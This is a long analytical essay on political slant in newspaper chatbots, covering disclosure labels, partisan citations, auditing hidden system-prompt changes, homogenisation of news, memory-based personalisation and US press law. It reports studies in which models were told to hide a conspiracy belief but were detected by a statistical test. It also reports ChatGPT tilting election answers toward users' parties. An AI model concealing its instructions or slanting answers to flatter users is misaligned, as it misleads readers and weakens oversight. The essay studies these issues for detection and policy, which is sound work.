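Readers can tell which way to correct for a text's slant when a label identifies that slant, but not when the label discloses only that a machine wrote the text.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested the first kind in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They gave 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about its author.

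The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference. The AI label and no label differed by 0.11 points, with a margin of error of just under two points, so an AI label might remove a small part of the effect but not most of it. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. But the word "expert" may have offset some distrust. Older people also responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

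*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists some studies that found a penalty for AI authorship. In one, people judged arguments labeled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written. But people can rate an argument poorly and still change their minds because of it, and Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people changed their minds.

Labels about politics have a clearer effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed not to make up evidence, then tried to change each person's mind in a short conversation.

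Before the conversation, some people read a general warning that AI systems may be biased, which had no detectable effect. Others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned against their party, and this reduced persuasion by 23%. A stronger version added the political donations of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. It reduced persuasion by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%.

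The reader in the training-scheme example should move 10 points instead of 30 once she learns of the slant, a cut of two thirds. The cut in this experiment was 28%, but the right cut was arguably close to zero, because ChatGPT argued for the economists' consensus on every topic, whichever party that consensus suited. Of the people who saw no warning, 34% gave up the mistaken belief entirely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strong warning, so if the economists are right, the warning made people less accurate.

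The warned participants also wrote more and argued more, which suggests that they were defending their side rather than calmly adjusting how likely they thought the chatbot's claims were. A political label can therefore reduce a chatbot's influence without improving anyone's judgement, and it will do the most harm when the chatbot is right.

Every political warning in the experiment concerned the opposing party. Most *Ledger* subscribers are conservatives, so a "conservative" label would disclose a slant toward their own side. DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't test how people respond to that kind of disclosure, which might well increase subscribers' trust. If so, the label would mainly put off progressives, few of whom subscribe.

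Noticing a slant unaided may not help much either. Fisher and colleagues found that people who recognised the bias in their model were influenced no less than people who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI shifted slightly less. Both findings are correlations, because the researchers didn't randomly assign who noticed the bias or knew about AI. For example, people may have noticed the bias mostly when the answers were especially one-sided, which would hide any benefit from noticing. The results are a reason not to rely on readers noticing a slant, but they don't prove that noticing is useless or that teaching people about AI would protect them.

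### Sources whose politics nobody mentions

A chatbot with no editorial line can still pass on a hidden slant from the sites it cites. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of this in Politico Magazine on 25 September 2026. It asked seven chatbots election questions and checked their answers for citations of partisan sites that resemble local newspapers. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

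The rates ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok, but the ranking is shaky because each chatbot gave only about two dozen answers. The questions involved twelve particular sites, so the overall figure probably exaggerates how often voters encounter such sources. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. None of this does much to explain why only one of the 168 answers included a disclosure.

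Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard pointed out that the progressive networks had published far more during the period. If that explains the difference, campaign groups can tilt a chatbot's answers by publishing a lot, without access to its instructions.

Readers can't tell from these sites' names that they should allow for a slant. Two of the sites, the Alaska Independent and the Alaska Navigator, covered Alaska's Senate race. American Independent Media is behind the Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind the Alaska Navigator.

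A month later, NPR found something similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive House races, 19 of its responses, about half, cited a network of apparent local news sites that promote Democrats. When asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, which describes itself as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan. All 16 of the Beacon's stories were about McCann.

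A site that will praise McCann whatever he does provides no evidence about him. In the earlier arithmetic, it would report success 100% of the time in both cases, so a reader who starts at 50% should stay there. If she takes the Beacon for an ordinary local paper and moves to 80%, she is 30 points too confident.

NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites, so ChatGPT could hardly have named the owner. It could still have mentioned that the Beacon had only written about one candidate. Where the owner is known, an operator could display the name beside each link, which would take little effort and wouldn't require the model to judge anyone's politics.

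Readers know they have trouble judging what chatbots tell them, but they don't know where the problem lies. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots said they found it easy to tell what was true.

### What users want to know about system prompts

In the survey by Neumann and colleagues, an overwhelming share of users also wanted openness about system prompts, the instructions behind the answers. They most wanted prompts to reflect privacy and freedom from bias. The sample was small, and people often ask for information they would never read, so the survey is better evidence of unease than of how many users would open a published prompt.

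Neumann and colleagues also warn that users may attribute a chatbot's behaviour to the model when it comes from an instruction. A subscriber who thinks "the AI looked at the research and concluded that the wage rise led to job losses" is treating the *Ledger*'s opinion as the finding of a neutral machine. She may know the paper's politics well and still not allow for them, because she doesn't think the paper is answering.

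Operators have some legitimate reasons to keep their prompts secret, since publishing a prompt can help people get around safety rules and lets competitors copy the operator's work. Neither reason applies to an instruction to give a conservative newspaper's view.

### Detecting a hidden line from outside

If an operator won't disclose its instructions, outsiders can look for their effects. The test that Kröger and Barkett used on Grok's prompt needs only the chatbot's answers. They adapted it from a method that Levin and colleagues designed to catch people who copy someone else's system prompt.

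An auditor writes a few open questions on a sensitive subject and asks the chatbot each one many times, because a model's answers vary by chance. Later, the auditor asks the same questions again. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists in each batch, and measures how similar the two averages are.

The auditor then has to decide whether the difference is bigger than chance would produce. For each question, the software pools the old and new answers, splits them at random into two groups, and measures the similarity again. It repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce groups as dissimilar as the old and new answers, the test flags a change.

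Kröger and Barkett tried this on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. When they added religious beliefs to the system prompt, the test correctly classified 95% to 98% of the pairs of batches, including pairs in which nothing had changed. In a harder version, they told the model to believe a particular conspiracy theory but not to mention it, and asked only general political questions. The test was right 98% to 100% of the time, which suggests that telling a model to be discreet doesn't hide its slant from a statistical test.

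But the test can't tell whether a difference in the answers is a slant. Even a spelling mistake in a system prompt can set it off, so someone still has to read the answers. An update to the underlying model could also trigger it, and the auditor couldn't tell whether the newspaper or the AI company was responsible. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At the 5% threshold, an auditor who checked an unchanged chatbot every day for a year should expect about 18 false alarms.

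A bigger problem is that comparing answers over time can't reveal a slant the chatbot has had since its launch. To detect one, the auditor would need a neutral baseline, such as the same model with no political instructions. But any operator's prompt will change the answers somewhat, even if it only asks for short answers and a friendly tone. The auditor could therefore ask about gardening as well as taxes. If the *Ledger*'s chatbot differed from the baseline much more on taxes, tone alone probably wouldn't explain it. This assumes that the auditor knows which model the paper uses and that the model itself is neutral, and neither is certain.

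Kröger and Barkett's experiments were also small and tested the method only on changes to the system prompt, not on fine-tuning or a slanted archive. An auditor can spot some source restrictions more simply by counting citations, as Axios did when it found that every answer from Truth Social's search tool cited Fox News.

### Branding, notices, published prompts and honest answers

The simplest form of disclosure is the operator's name. Most people in Calder know what to expect when they see the *Ledger*'s masthead, but newcomers don't, and the Kalamazoo Beacon shows how easily a campaign can imitate a local paper. A name can also mislead readers. Truth Social's search tool is branded as conservative, yet it scored left of centre on the Political Compass Test, so a reader who corrected for a conservative slant would have made the error worse.

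A notice works for people who don't know the brand if it gives the direction of the slant. "AI can be biased" is too vague to help, judging by the experiment with ChatGPT. "This chatbot gives the conservative view of the *Calder Ledger*" is specific enough. It is more useful inside the answer than at the foot of the page, because it stays with the text when someone copies it and sends it to a friend. The *Ledger*'s prompt already requires this. Not every operator will volunteer such a notice, and the political warnings that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested also made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

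A published system prompt would reveal the *Voice*'s instruction to leave out findings of job losses, while a brand or a notice would not. Few subscribers would read the prompt, but the *Ledger*'s reporters would, and one of them could write about it. The *Voice* might drop the instruction to avoid that story.

Even a published prompt doesn't show fine-tuning, how the archive is ranked or edits to the finished answer. It can also go out of date quickly, as xAI changed Grok's political instructions several times within a week. Readers also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. Levin and colleagues' method for checking whether a service runs on a known prompt could help. An auditor could give the published prompt to the same model and compare its answers with the live chatbot's. For a newspaper chatbot that draws on an archive, the auditor would also need the same articles.

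The last form of disclosure is a truthful answer when a reader asks whether the chatbot has instructions to take a side. It reaches only readers who think to ask, and someone looking up an unfamiliar topic may not. A false answer does more damage than silence, because a reader who asks is trying to work out how far to discount what the chatbot says, and a denial leads her to stop discounting it. OpenAI's example of a chatbot that opposes affirmative action doesn't meet this standard, because its answer never mentions the operator. The *Ledger* could protect any trade secrets by keeping the wording of its prompt private and still have its chatbot say, "Yes, the paper asks me to give its conservative view."

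## Would neutral models make the news more alike?

A rule about editorial lines would affect every newspaper that uses the same model, so it could change the news as a whole. This could happen even if each paper labelled its chatbot honestly, because a label helps the readers of one newspaper.

Opponents of enforced neutrality fear that a few AI companies would apply one idea of balance to thousands of outlets and erase real differences between them. Supporters fear that if every chatbot follows its outlet's line, *Ledger* readers and *Voice* readers may end up with separate accounts of the same events. An operator that writes no political instructions gets the AI company's default, so mild uniformity already exists.

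### Two kinds of pluralism

External pluralism means that the public gets a range of views because outlets differ, and each may have its own editorial line. Internal pluralism means that a single outlet presents several sides. Britain has long had both, with partisan newspapers alongside broadcasters that must be impartial.

People who defend custom lines rely on external pluralism, which works only if the outlets differ and if some readers, or at least rival journalists, look at more than one. People who defend neutral models rely on internal pluralism, which protects the many readers who use a single source, but someone has to decide which sides to include. If both Calder papers ran OpenAI's default, every reader would see the best arguments for and against the wage increase. But if the model never mentioned a third option, such as topping up low wages through the tax system, nobody in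 Calder would hear about it from either chatbot.

*AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes software that builds internal pluralism into news articles. The user picks a Reddit discussion, and GPT-4o lists reasons to agree and disagree, summarises each side, merges the summaries and expands the result into an article. A second model flags sentences as biased, and a third offers neutral rewrites. The resulting article may well include more viewpoints than a typical opinion piece. But the process involves no interviews, and twenty newspapers that used it on the same discussion would publish much the same article.

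### Counting independent voices

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a tool can improve each organisation's decisions and still make the overall result worse. In its model, two employers hire from the same pool of applicants, and each can rank them with a shared algorithm or with its own less accurate human judgement. If both use the algorithm, they can make worse hires overall than if both had relied on people. The first employer takes the top applicant and the second takes the next one from the same list, so both choices are subject to the same errors. An independent ranking would have reassessed the remaining applicants.

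The same thing could happen to a state's press, though the comparison is loose because newspapers don't compete for a single applicant. Even if a model made fewer mistakes than the average reporter, readers could be worse off if every paper used it, because no paper would catch the others' errors.

*Picking on the Same Person?* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested whether systems built from shared parts fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably made the failures more alike, but sharing an underlying model had mixed effects that depended on how the builders adapted it. Newspapers that share a model therefore have some room to make it behave differently.

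A standard formula from statistics shows how much correlation matters. Treat each outlet's account of an event as the truth plus an error, which might be a wrong fact or a distorted emphasis. Averaging many accounts cancels out independent errors, but it can't remove an error that all of them share. If *n* outlets have errors with an average correlation of *r*, together they are worth this many independent ones:

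effective voices = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Average correlation (r) | What 20 outlets are worth | The most that any number of outlets could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 voices | No limit |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The limit in the last column is 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand newspapers would count for no more than two independent ones, so launching more newspapers on the same model would add almost nothing.

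Using a single *r* assumes that every pair of outlets is equally correlated and that their errors are about the same size, but real outlets come in clusters. Suppose ten papers share one model and make identical errors, while ten others share a second model whose errors are unrelated to the first's. The average correlation is 0.47 and the formula gives two voices, which is right for the state as a whole, but someone who subscribes to two papers in the same cluster hears only one voice.

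The correlation can also be negative. If the *Ledger* tends to overstate job losses whenever the *Voice* understates them, *r* might be −0.5, and the two papers would be worth 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4 voices because their errors partly cancel. This is a good argument for opposed editorial lines, though only people who read both papers benefit.

Nobody seems to have measured *r* for newspapers' chatbots, and it probably differs between the layers of an editorial line, because instructions can push two papers' opinions apart while their facts still come from the same model. For example, both chatbots might wrongly state that Calder's wage increase exempted farm workers. If each paper made this kind of mistake independently 5% of the time, both would make it in 1 case in 400. If they shared a model with the same error rate, both would make it in 1 case in 20. Careful readers have good reason to believe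 a claim that a conservative and a progressive paper agree on, so the papers' political differences would make the shared mistake more convincing.

### How many people get news through AI

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main news source. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and it is above the overall rate among people on the far left (16%) and far right (15%). YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for the institute's annual survey, which produced these figures.

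Chatbots therefore still supplement most people's news. But a third of those who use them for news have asked one how reliable a news source is, which gives a few models some influence over the reputations of thousands of outlets. In the 27 markets where the institute asked about clicking through to the original story, about 9% of all respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often click through, so more than half of the users don't regularly see the original.

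These figures don't include AI text in newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran detection software on more than 185,000 articles from the summer of 2025 and found signs of AI use in 9.1%, much of it at a subset of smaller outlets. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) found that AI use had grown roughly tenfold at local outlets since ChatGPT's launch and much less at major ones. Small papers with few reporters have the most to gain from using a model, but they also have the least original material to make their articles different from other papers'.

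### Have models made writing more alike?

The best-known evidence that models all write alike is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). In its main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers seemed to fall into two groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. Software also scored the similarity of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with identical texts scoring 1. Even under a setting meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8.

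Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this score was compared with the wrong baseline, pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which score about 0.11. Two short metaphors for time, one about a river and one about a thief, typically score around 0.7 because they share a form and a subject. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs, whose ideas differ, exceed 0.8. The pairs behind the original score exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison implied.

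The tests by Schaeffer and colleagues also lack a human baseline. In them, 80.5% of answers from 15 newer models compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and the tests don't show whether models make it more often. Metaphors are also a poor stand-in for news reports, because newspapers, unlike poets, should often say the same thing, such as who won an election. Convergence in news is a problem when the shared version is wrong or leaves out something that matters.

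Studies of people writing with AI are closer to newsroom work. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several controlled experiments. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays by different people became less diverse when they wrote with a model trained to follow instructions. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. As with the two employers, each writer has a reason to use the tool, but the group loses variety. The loss can also favour one culture. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found that suggestions moved Indian participants' essays closer to American ones.

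An experiment on political writing bears more directly on the *Ledger*. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three models polish texts with neutral instructions, such as to rephrase them or correct the grammar. The meaning barely changed, but software trained to guess an author's party from 710 congressional texts scored 0.66 on the originals and 0.59 on the rewritten versions, where random guessing scores 0.49. Light editing had removed about two fifths of the software's advantage over guessing. The added errors leaned towards labelling Republicans as Democrats. A conservative columnist who asks a model only to tidy up a draft might therefore get back something that sounds less conservative. The models were GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and an early Gemini, so newer ones may behave differently.

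Evidence from published news is weaker. Sourati and colleagues also studied 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of local news sites. Variation in writing complexity fell sharply when ChatGPT launched, but the amount of AI text in a given month didn't reliably predict later falls, and the data ended only a year after the launch. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) compared roughly 30,000 articles from 2018 with as many from 2024. Words typical of AI rose from 0.23% to 0.35% of the text, yet vocabulary was no less diverse. However, the study measured diversity by repetition within each article, so if twenty newspapers all adopted the same rich vocabulary, their articles would still score well even though the newspapers had become more alike.

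Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for words that models overuse by giving GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of sentences from old news stories and comparing its endings with the originals. In English, forms of "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. The 20 words the model most overused in each language became 15.1% more common in news on average between 2020–21 and 2023–24, while comparison words became 4.5% less common. But the overused words declined in eight of the 34 languages, and *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), which studied New York Times articles, found little change in human-written news. Changes in word choice also don't show that reporters' political views have changed. There seems to be no good study of whether AI has made political framing more alike across newspapers.

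### The same few sources

The evidence on sources is stronger. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared the news sites that AI systems cite with the sites people visit. Economists measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. Four outlets with 25% each score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and one outlet with the whole market scores 10,000.

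By this measure, AI citations were more concentrated than web traffic for all five systems in the main dataset, by a factor of 1.23 for Grok and 2.08 for Gemini. The systems also agreed with one another more than their audiences' habits would explain. The correlation between two systems' rankings of outlets was 0.65, compared with about 0.26 if each had followed traffic and otherwise chosen independently. The formula for effective voices is meant for errors, so it applies only loosely to citations, but at a correlation of 0.65 it would make five AI systems equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

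Carragher estimates that US news concentration would rise by 33% if Google's AI summaries handled all search traffic and readers followed their citations. By comparison, the October 2026 merger that put CBS News and CNN under one owner raised it by 10%. Carragher's scenario is speculative, since most people don't click on AI citations. Some extra concentration may also be unavoidable, because AI systems cite only a few sources per answer.

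The concentration of news sources varies between AI companies, however. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that 20 outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, compared with 31.9% for Google's and 28.5% for Perplexity's. Two news agencies, Reuters and the Associated Press, made up over a third of OpenAI's total. Newspapers relied on the same agencies long before chatbots, so part of this uniformity is old. But the gap between the companies suggests that an AI company could broaden its sources considerably without changing anyone's editorial line.

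### Would separate instructions restore the differences?

If shared models make outlets more alike, the obvious remedy is to let each outlet write its own instructions. Persona tests by Bućan and colleagues showed that such instructions clearly change a model's stance.

They may do less to widen the range of ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of how widely the answers spread. But when another model sorted the answers by their central idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The most common idea did fall from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be sorted.

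Other research on personas has had mixed results. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) found that more varied personas produced more varied answers. That suggests a newspaper would get more distinctive answers by describing its town, readers and history than by adding the word "conservative". But *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes "persona collapse", in which the differences between personas disappear even when a model is given many distinct ones. *Beyond the Hivemind* (2026) attributes this to training that ranks safety and usefulness above a persona's quirks.

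Models can also become more alike when they see one another's answers, according to research cited in *More Is Not More* (2026). A newspaper's chatbot that searches the web may already be exposed to this effect if much of what it finds is AI-written copy from other newspapers.

None of these experiments used newspapers' real prompts. A direct test would ask the chatbots of twenty outlets about the same fifty events and count the distinct facts, sources and explanations in their answers. It would then repeat this without the outlets' instructions, and again with each outlet's archive attached. The instructions alone would probably not add many facts, because a prompt contains no reporting.

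In the Calder example, the restaurant association and the night cleaner came from the papers' own reporting. A publisher that wants its chatbot to differ from its rival's should therefore invest in its archive and reporters before its prompt.

Using models from different companies should help too. Carragher found that people who consult several AI systems see noticeably more news outlets than people who use only one, even though the systems include some of the same outlets.

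### What a pluralist model could do

Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can reflect a range of views.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | A question about Calder's wage increase |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Shows the range of reasonable views in one answer | Every reader sees the main cases for and against |
| Steerable | Takes a particular view on request | The *Ledger*'s chatbot opposes it and the *Voice*'s supports it |
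| Distributional | Gives each view as often as a population holds it | If 60% of Calder supports it, so do about 60% of the answers |

Overton pluralism gives each outlet internal pluralism, and steerable pluralism lets outlets provide external pluralism. OpenAI's rules combine the two in one model by making balance the default and letting operators override it. Distributional pluralism suits researchers who want to simulate a survey, but it would suit a newspaper badly because each subscriber would get one randomly chosen political opinion and never see the others.

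Overton pluralism still needs someone to decide which views are reasonable. Partly for that reason, Jillian Fisher, who also led the experiments on biased models and city budgets, and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no model can be fully neutral. Training data and developers' choices also carry political assumptions, and people with different politics judge the same answer differently. Fisher and colleagues think companies can still approximate neutrality. A model can present several reasonable views in one answer or disclose the answer's slant, and it can treat matching requests from left and right alike. They also suggest looking for neutrality across the whole market, where models with different outlooks balance one another. By that measure, partisan chatbots could contribute to neutrality if they really differ and people can choose between them.

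### Neutral in which language?

If neutrality were a fixed point, a model asked for a neutral article should take the same position whatever language the request is in. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models, 16 languages and 14 political topics. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. Software then placed the neutral passages on a scale between the model's own passages for and against.

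The neutral point varied with the language, which accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, while the choice of model accounted for 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so an AI company couldn't fix the problem with a single correction for a language such as Spanish. Switching suppliers wouldn't fix it either, because the average of ten models predicted the eleventh's pattern fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61.

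These percentages need caution because systematic differences made up only 12% of the variation, and the rest came from how the researchers worded each request. The researchers also translated each phrase only once, so some of the language effect may come from the translations. But both points make it harder to say where a model's neutral position is. If Calder had a large Spanish-speaking population, two neighbours could ask the same neutral chatbot about immigration, one in English and one in Spanish, and get differently balanced answers.

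The sources a model cites also change with the language of the question. In Carragher's data, 16.7% of citations to a country's outlets went to state-controlled media when people asked in the national language, against 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China accounted for most of that gap.

Amayuelas and colleagues also had a model judge whether matching requests for the two sides got equal help, and it rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven. The uneven pairs were concentrated in gender, immigration and climate change, and favoured the same side in all 11 models. An AI company that imposed its current default on every newspaper would therefore give them all the same tilt on the subjects where they disagree most. Better training might shrink the tilt, but until it does, opponents of enforced neutrality have a valid objection.

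### Separate answers for separate readers

Supporters of neutral models can also point to evidence of fragmentation. When Axios compared Truth Social's search tool with Perplexity's public version, the two shared no sources, but most of their answers were similar. Sharing a model reduces the number of independent voices, but it also kept these two accounts of events fairly close.

A chatbot with no editorial line can still fragment its audience by adapting to each user. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) told ChatGPT fictional users' views on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes without naming a party. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. Answers for the conservative user mentioned "economy" and "local" more, while answers for the progressive user mentioned "democracy" and "global" more. The study used only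 three accounts and invented users, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

A larger test, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), used real people's accounts. In the last days before the November midterms, researchers at Princeton recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension asked each election question four times from a participant's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Asking twice under each setting showed how much the answers varied by chance. Two models from different companies then rated every answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), with no information about which setting had produced it.

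With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. ChatGPT outright recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Memory changed the emphasis of answers, but the researchers found no substantial change in sources or tone. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) also reports that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

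Some answers changed much more than the average. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off, but with memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The results are preliminary, and language models judged the answers. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that a separate MIT team studying how election answers vary by user told the New York Times it was too early for firm conclusions about bias.

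The shift appeared in ChatGPT, a first-party product with no newspaper's line in its instructions, so a neutral default doesn't guarantee everyone the same account. The average shift is too small to amount to an echo chamber. Personal slant is also harder to check than an editorial line. Any reporter can subscribe to the *Ledger* and see what its chatbot tells conservatives, but the Princeton researchers needed 160 volunteers to give software access to their accounts. An AI company that wants its neutral product to give everyone the same facts could start by switching memory off for questions about elections.

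## Who may decide the line, the publisher, the AI company or the state?

If one AI company's idea of balance can spread to every newspaper that uses its model, it matters who has the authority to set a chatbot's politics. In Calder, three parties could claim that authority: the *Ledger*, the company that trained its model, and the state government. US law mostly protects the newspaper and the company from the government, but it helps much less when the two disagree with each other.

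### The three claims

The *Ledger*'s claim to decide rests on press freedom and on its responsibility for what it publishes. Its editor's name is on the masthead, and anyone the paper defames can sue it. Using a chatbot to do the writing doesn't obviously end that responsibility. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

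But press freedom, which protects the *Ledger* from the government, doesn't entitle the paper to another firm's help, just as it doesn't oblige a freelance columnist to write what the editor wants. The paper is also less accountable than it seems. No editor reads the chatbot's answers before subscribers do, and a libel suit requires an injured person, so nobody could sue the *Voice* for leaving out a study of young restaurant workers.

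The AI company can argue that its training shaped every sentence the model writes and that the public will blame it for bad ones. It may also have a right not to help with speech it objects to. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled that Colorado couldn't force a designer to make wedding websites for same-sex couples, because the sites would be her own expression.

That comparison is weak for a company whose software writes for thousands of customers its staff have never met. Few readers would mistake a *Ledger* editorial for OpenAI's opinion. Courts also don't always hold the company liable for what its model writes. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an embezzler, partly because the company warns users about errors. Neither subscribers nor voters chose the company, yet its refusal to express a view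 could remove that view from hundreds of outlets at once.

A government can argue that elections belong to everyone, so no private firm should be free to tilt what millions of voters read. This argument has legal force in Europe. In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Moldova's decision to take away the licence of NIT, a television channel with one-sided news, because states may require balance within a channel to protect pluralism.

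Letting officials judge balance is dangerous because they usually answer to politicians who want to win the next election. NIT's news, for example, favoured the main opposition party. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) make this objection in the American context for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, they write that "the government may not install itself as the arbiter of truth."

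### Newspapers, broadcasters and platforms in US law

In 1972 the *Miami Herald* attacked Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader who was running for the Florida legislature. A Florida law required a newspaper that criticised a candidate to print the candidate's reply, free and just as prominently. The Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). It reasoned that space costs money and that editors who had to give it away might avoid controversy. It added that the law would be unconstitutional even if replies cost nothing, because choosing what to print is the editor's job.

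Publishing a reply in a chatbot costs almost nothing, so only the second reason helps the *Ledger*. That reason is probably enough to stop Calder from making the paper's chatbot add the case for the wage increase, provided that courts treat the chatbot's answers as the paper's own speech.

Broadcasters have had less freedom. From 1949 the Fairness Doctrine, a policy of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), required licensed stations to cover controversial issues and air contrasting views. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Red Lion v. FCC* (1969), along with a rule giving people attacked on air a chance to reply. The Court reasoned that far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government could make licence holders share the frequencies. The FCC abandoned the doctrine in 1987, arguing that it led stations to avoid controversy. The Court has never overruled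 *Red Lion*, but in 1997 it declined to extend the scarcity argument to the internet.

Leading models are scarce too, because they cost so much to train, and someone who wants balance rules for chatbots could cite that scarcity. The Court has already considered this kind of scarcity in Tornillo, where Tornillo's side argued that a few rich owners controlled the press and shut out other views. The Court took the complaint seriously but still refused to let the state compel publication.

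Cable television might be a better precedent. In 1997 the Supreme Court let Congress require cable companies to carry local stations, partly because a cable company controlled which channels reached its subscribers. The requirement applied whatever the stations' politics. If one AI company ever had similar control, courts might uphold a law requiring it to serve all newspapers on equal terms, but they would be much less likely to uphold one requiring the newspapers' chatbots to be balanced.

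*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) comes closest to the AI company's position. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts, because their legislators thought the platforms were suppressing conservatives. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws might apply to. But the majority said that a platform is expressing itself when it compiles other people's posts by its own standards, and that a state can't interfere merely to get a better balance of views.

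By that reasoning, Texas probably couldn't order OpenAI to write for the *Ledger* on the grounds that too many chatbots lean left. The *Ledger* couldn't use the First Amendment against OpenAI either, because the amendment restricts governments, not companies. The paper would have to rely on its contract, and would have a constitutional case only if officials were behind OpenAI's refusal. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held that a regulator may not coerce companies into cutting ties with a group because of its views, so a governor who threatened OpenAI until it dropped the *Ledger* would have a weak defense.

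### What the courts have left open

The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's answer is speech, or whose speech it would be. EFF (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects a developer's design choices, the outputs they produce and users' right to receive those outputs. But in May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, as protected speech. The two sides later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on the point.

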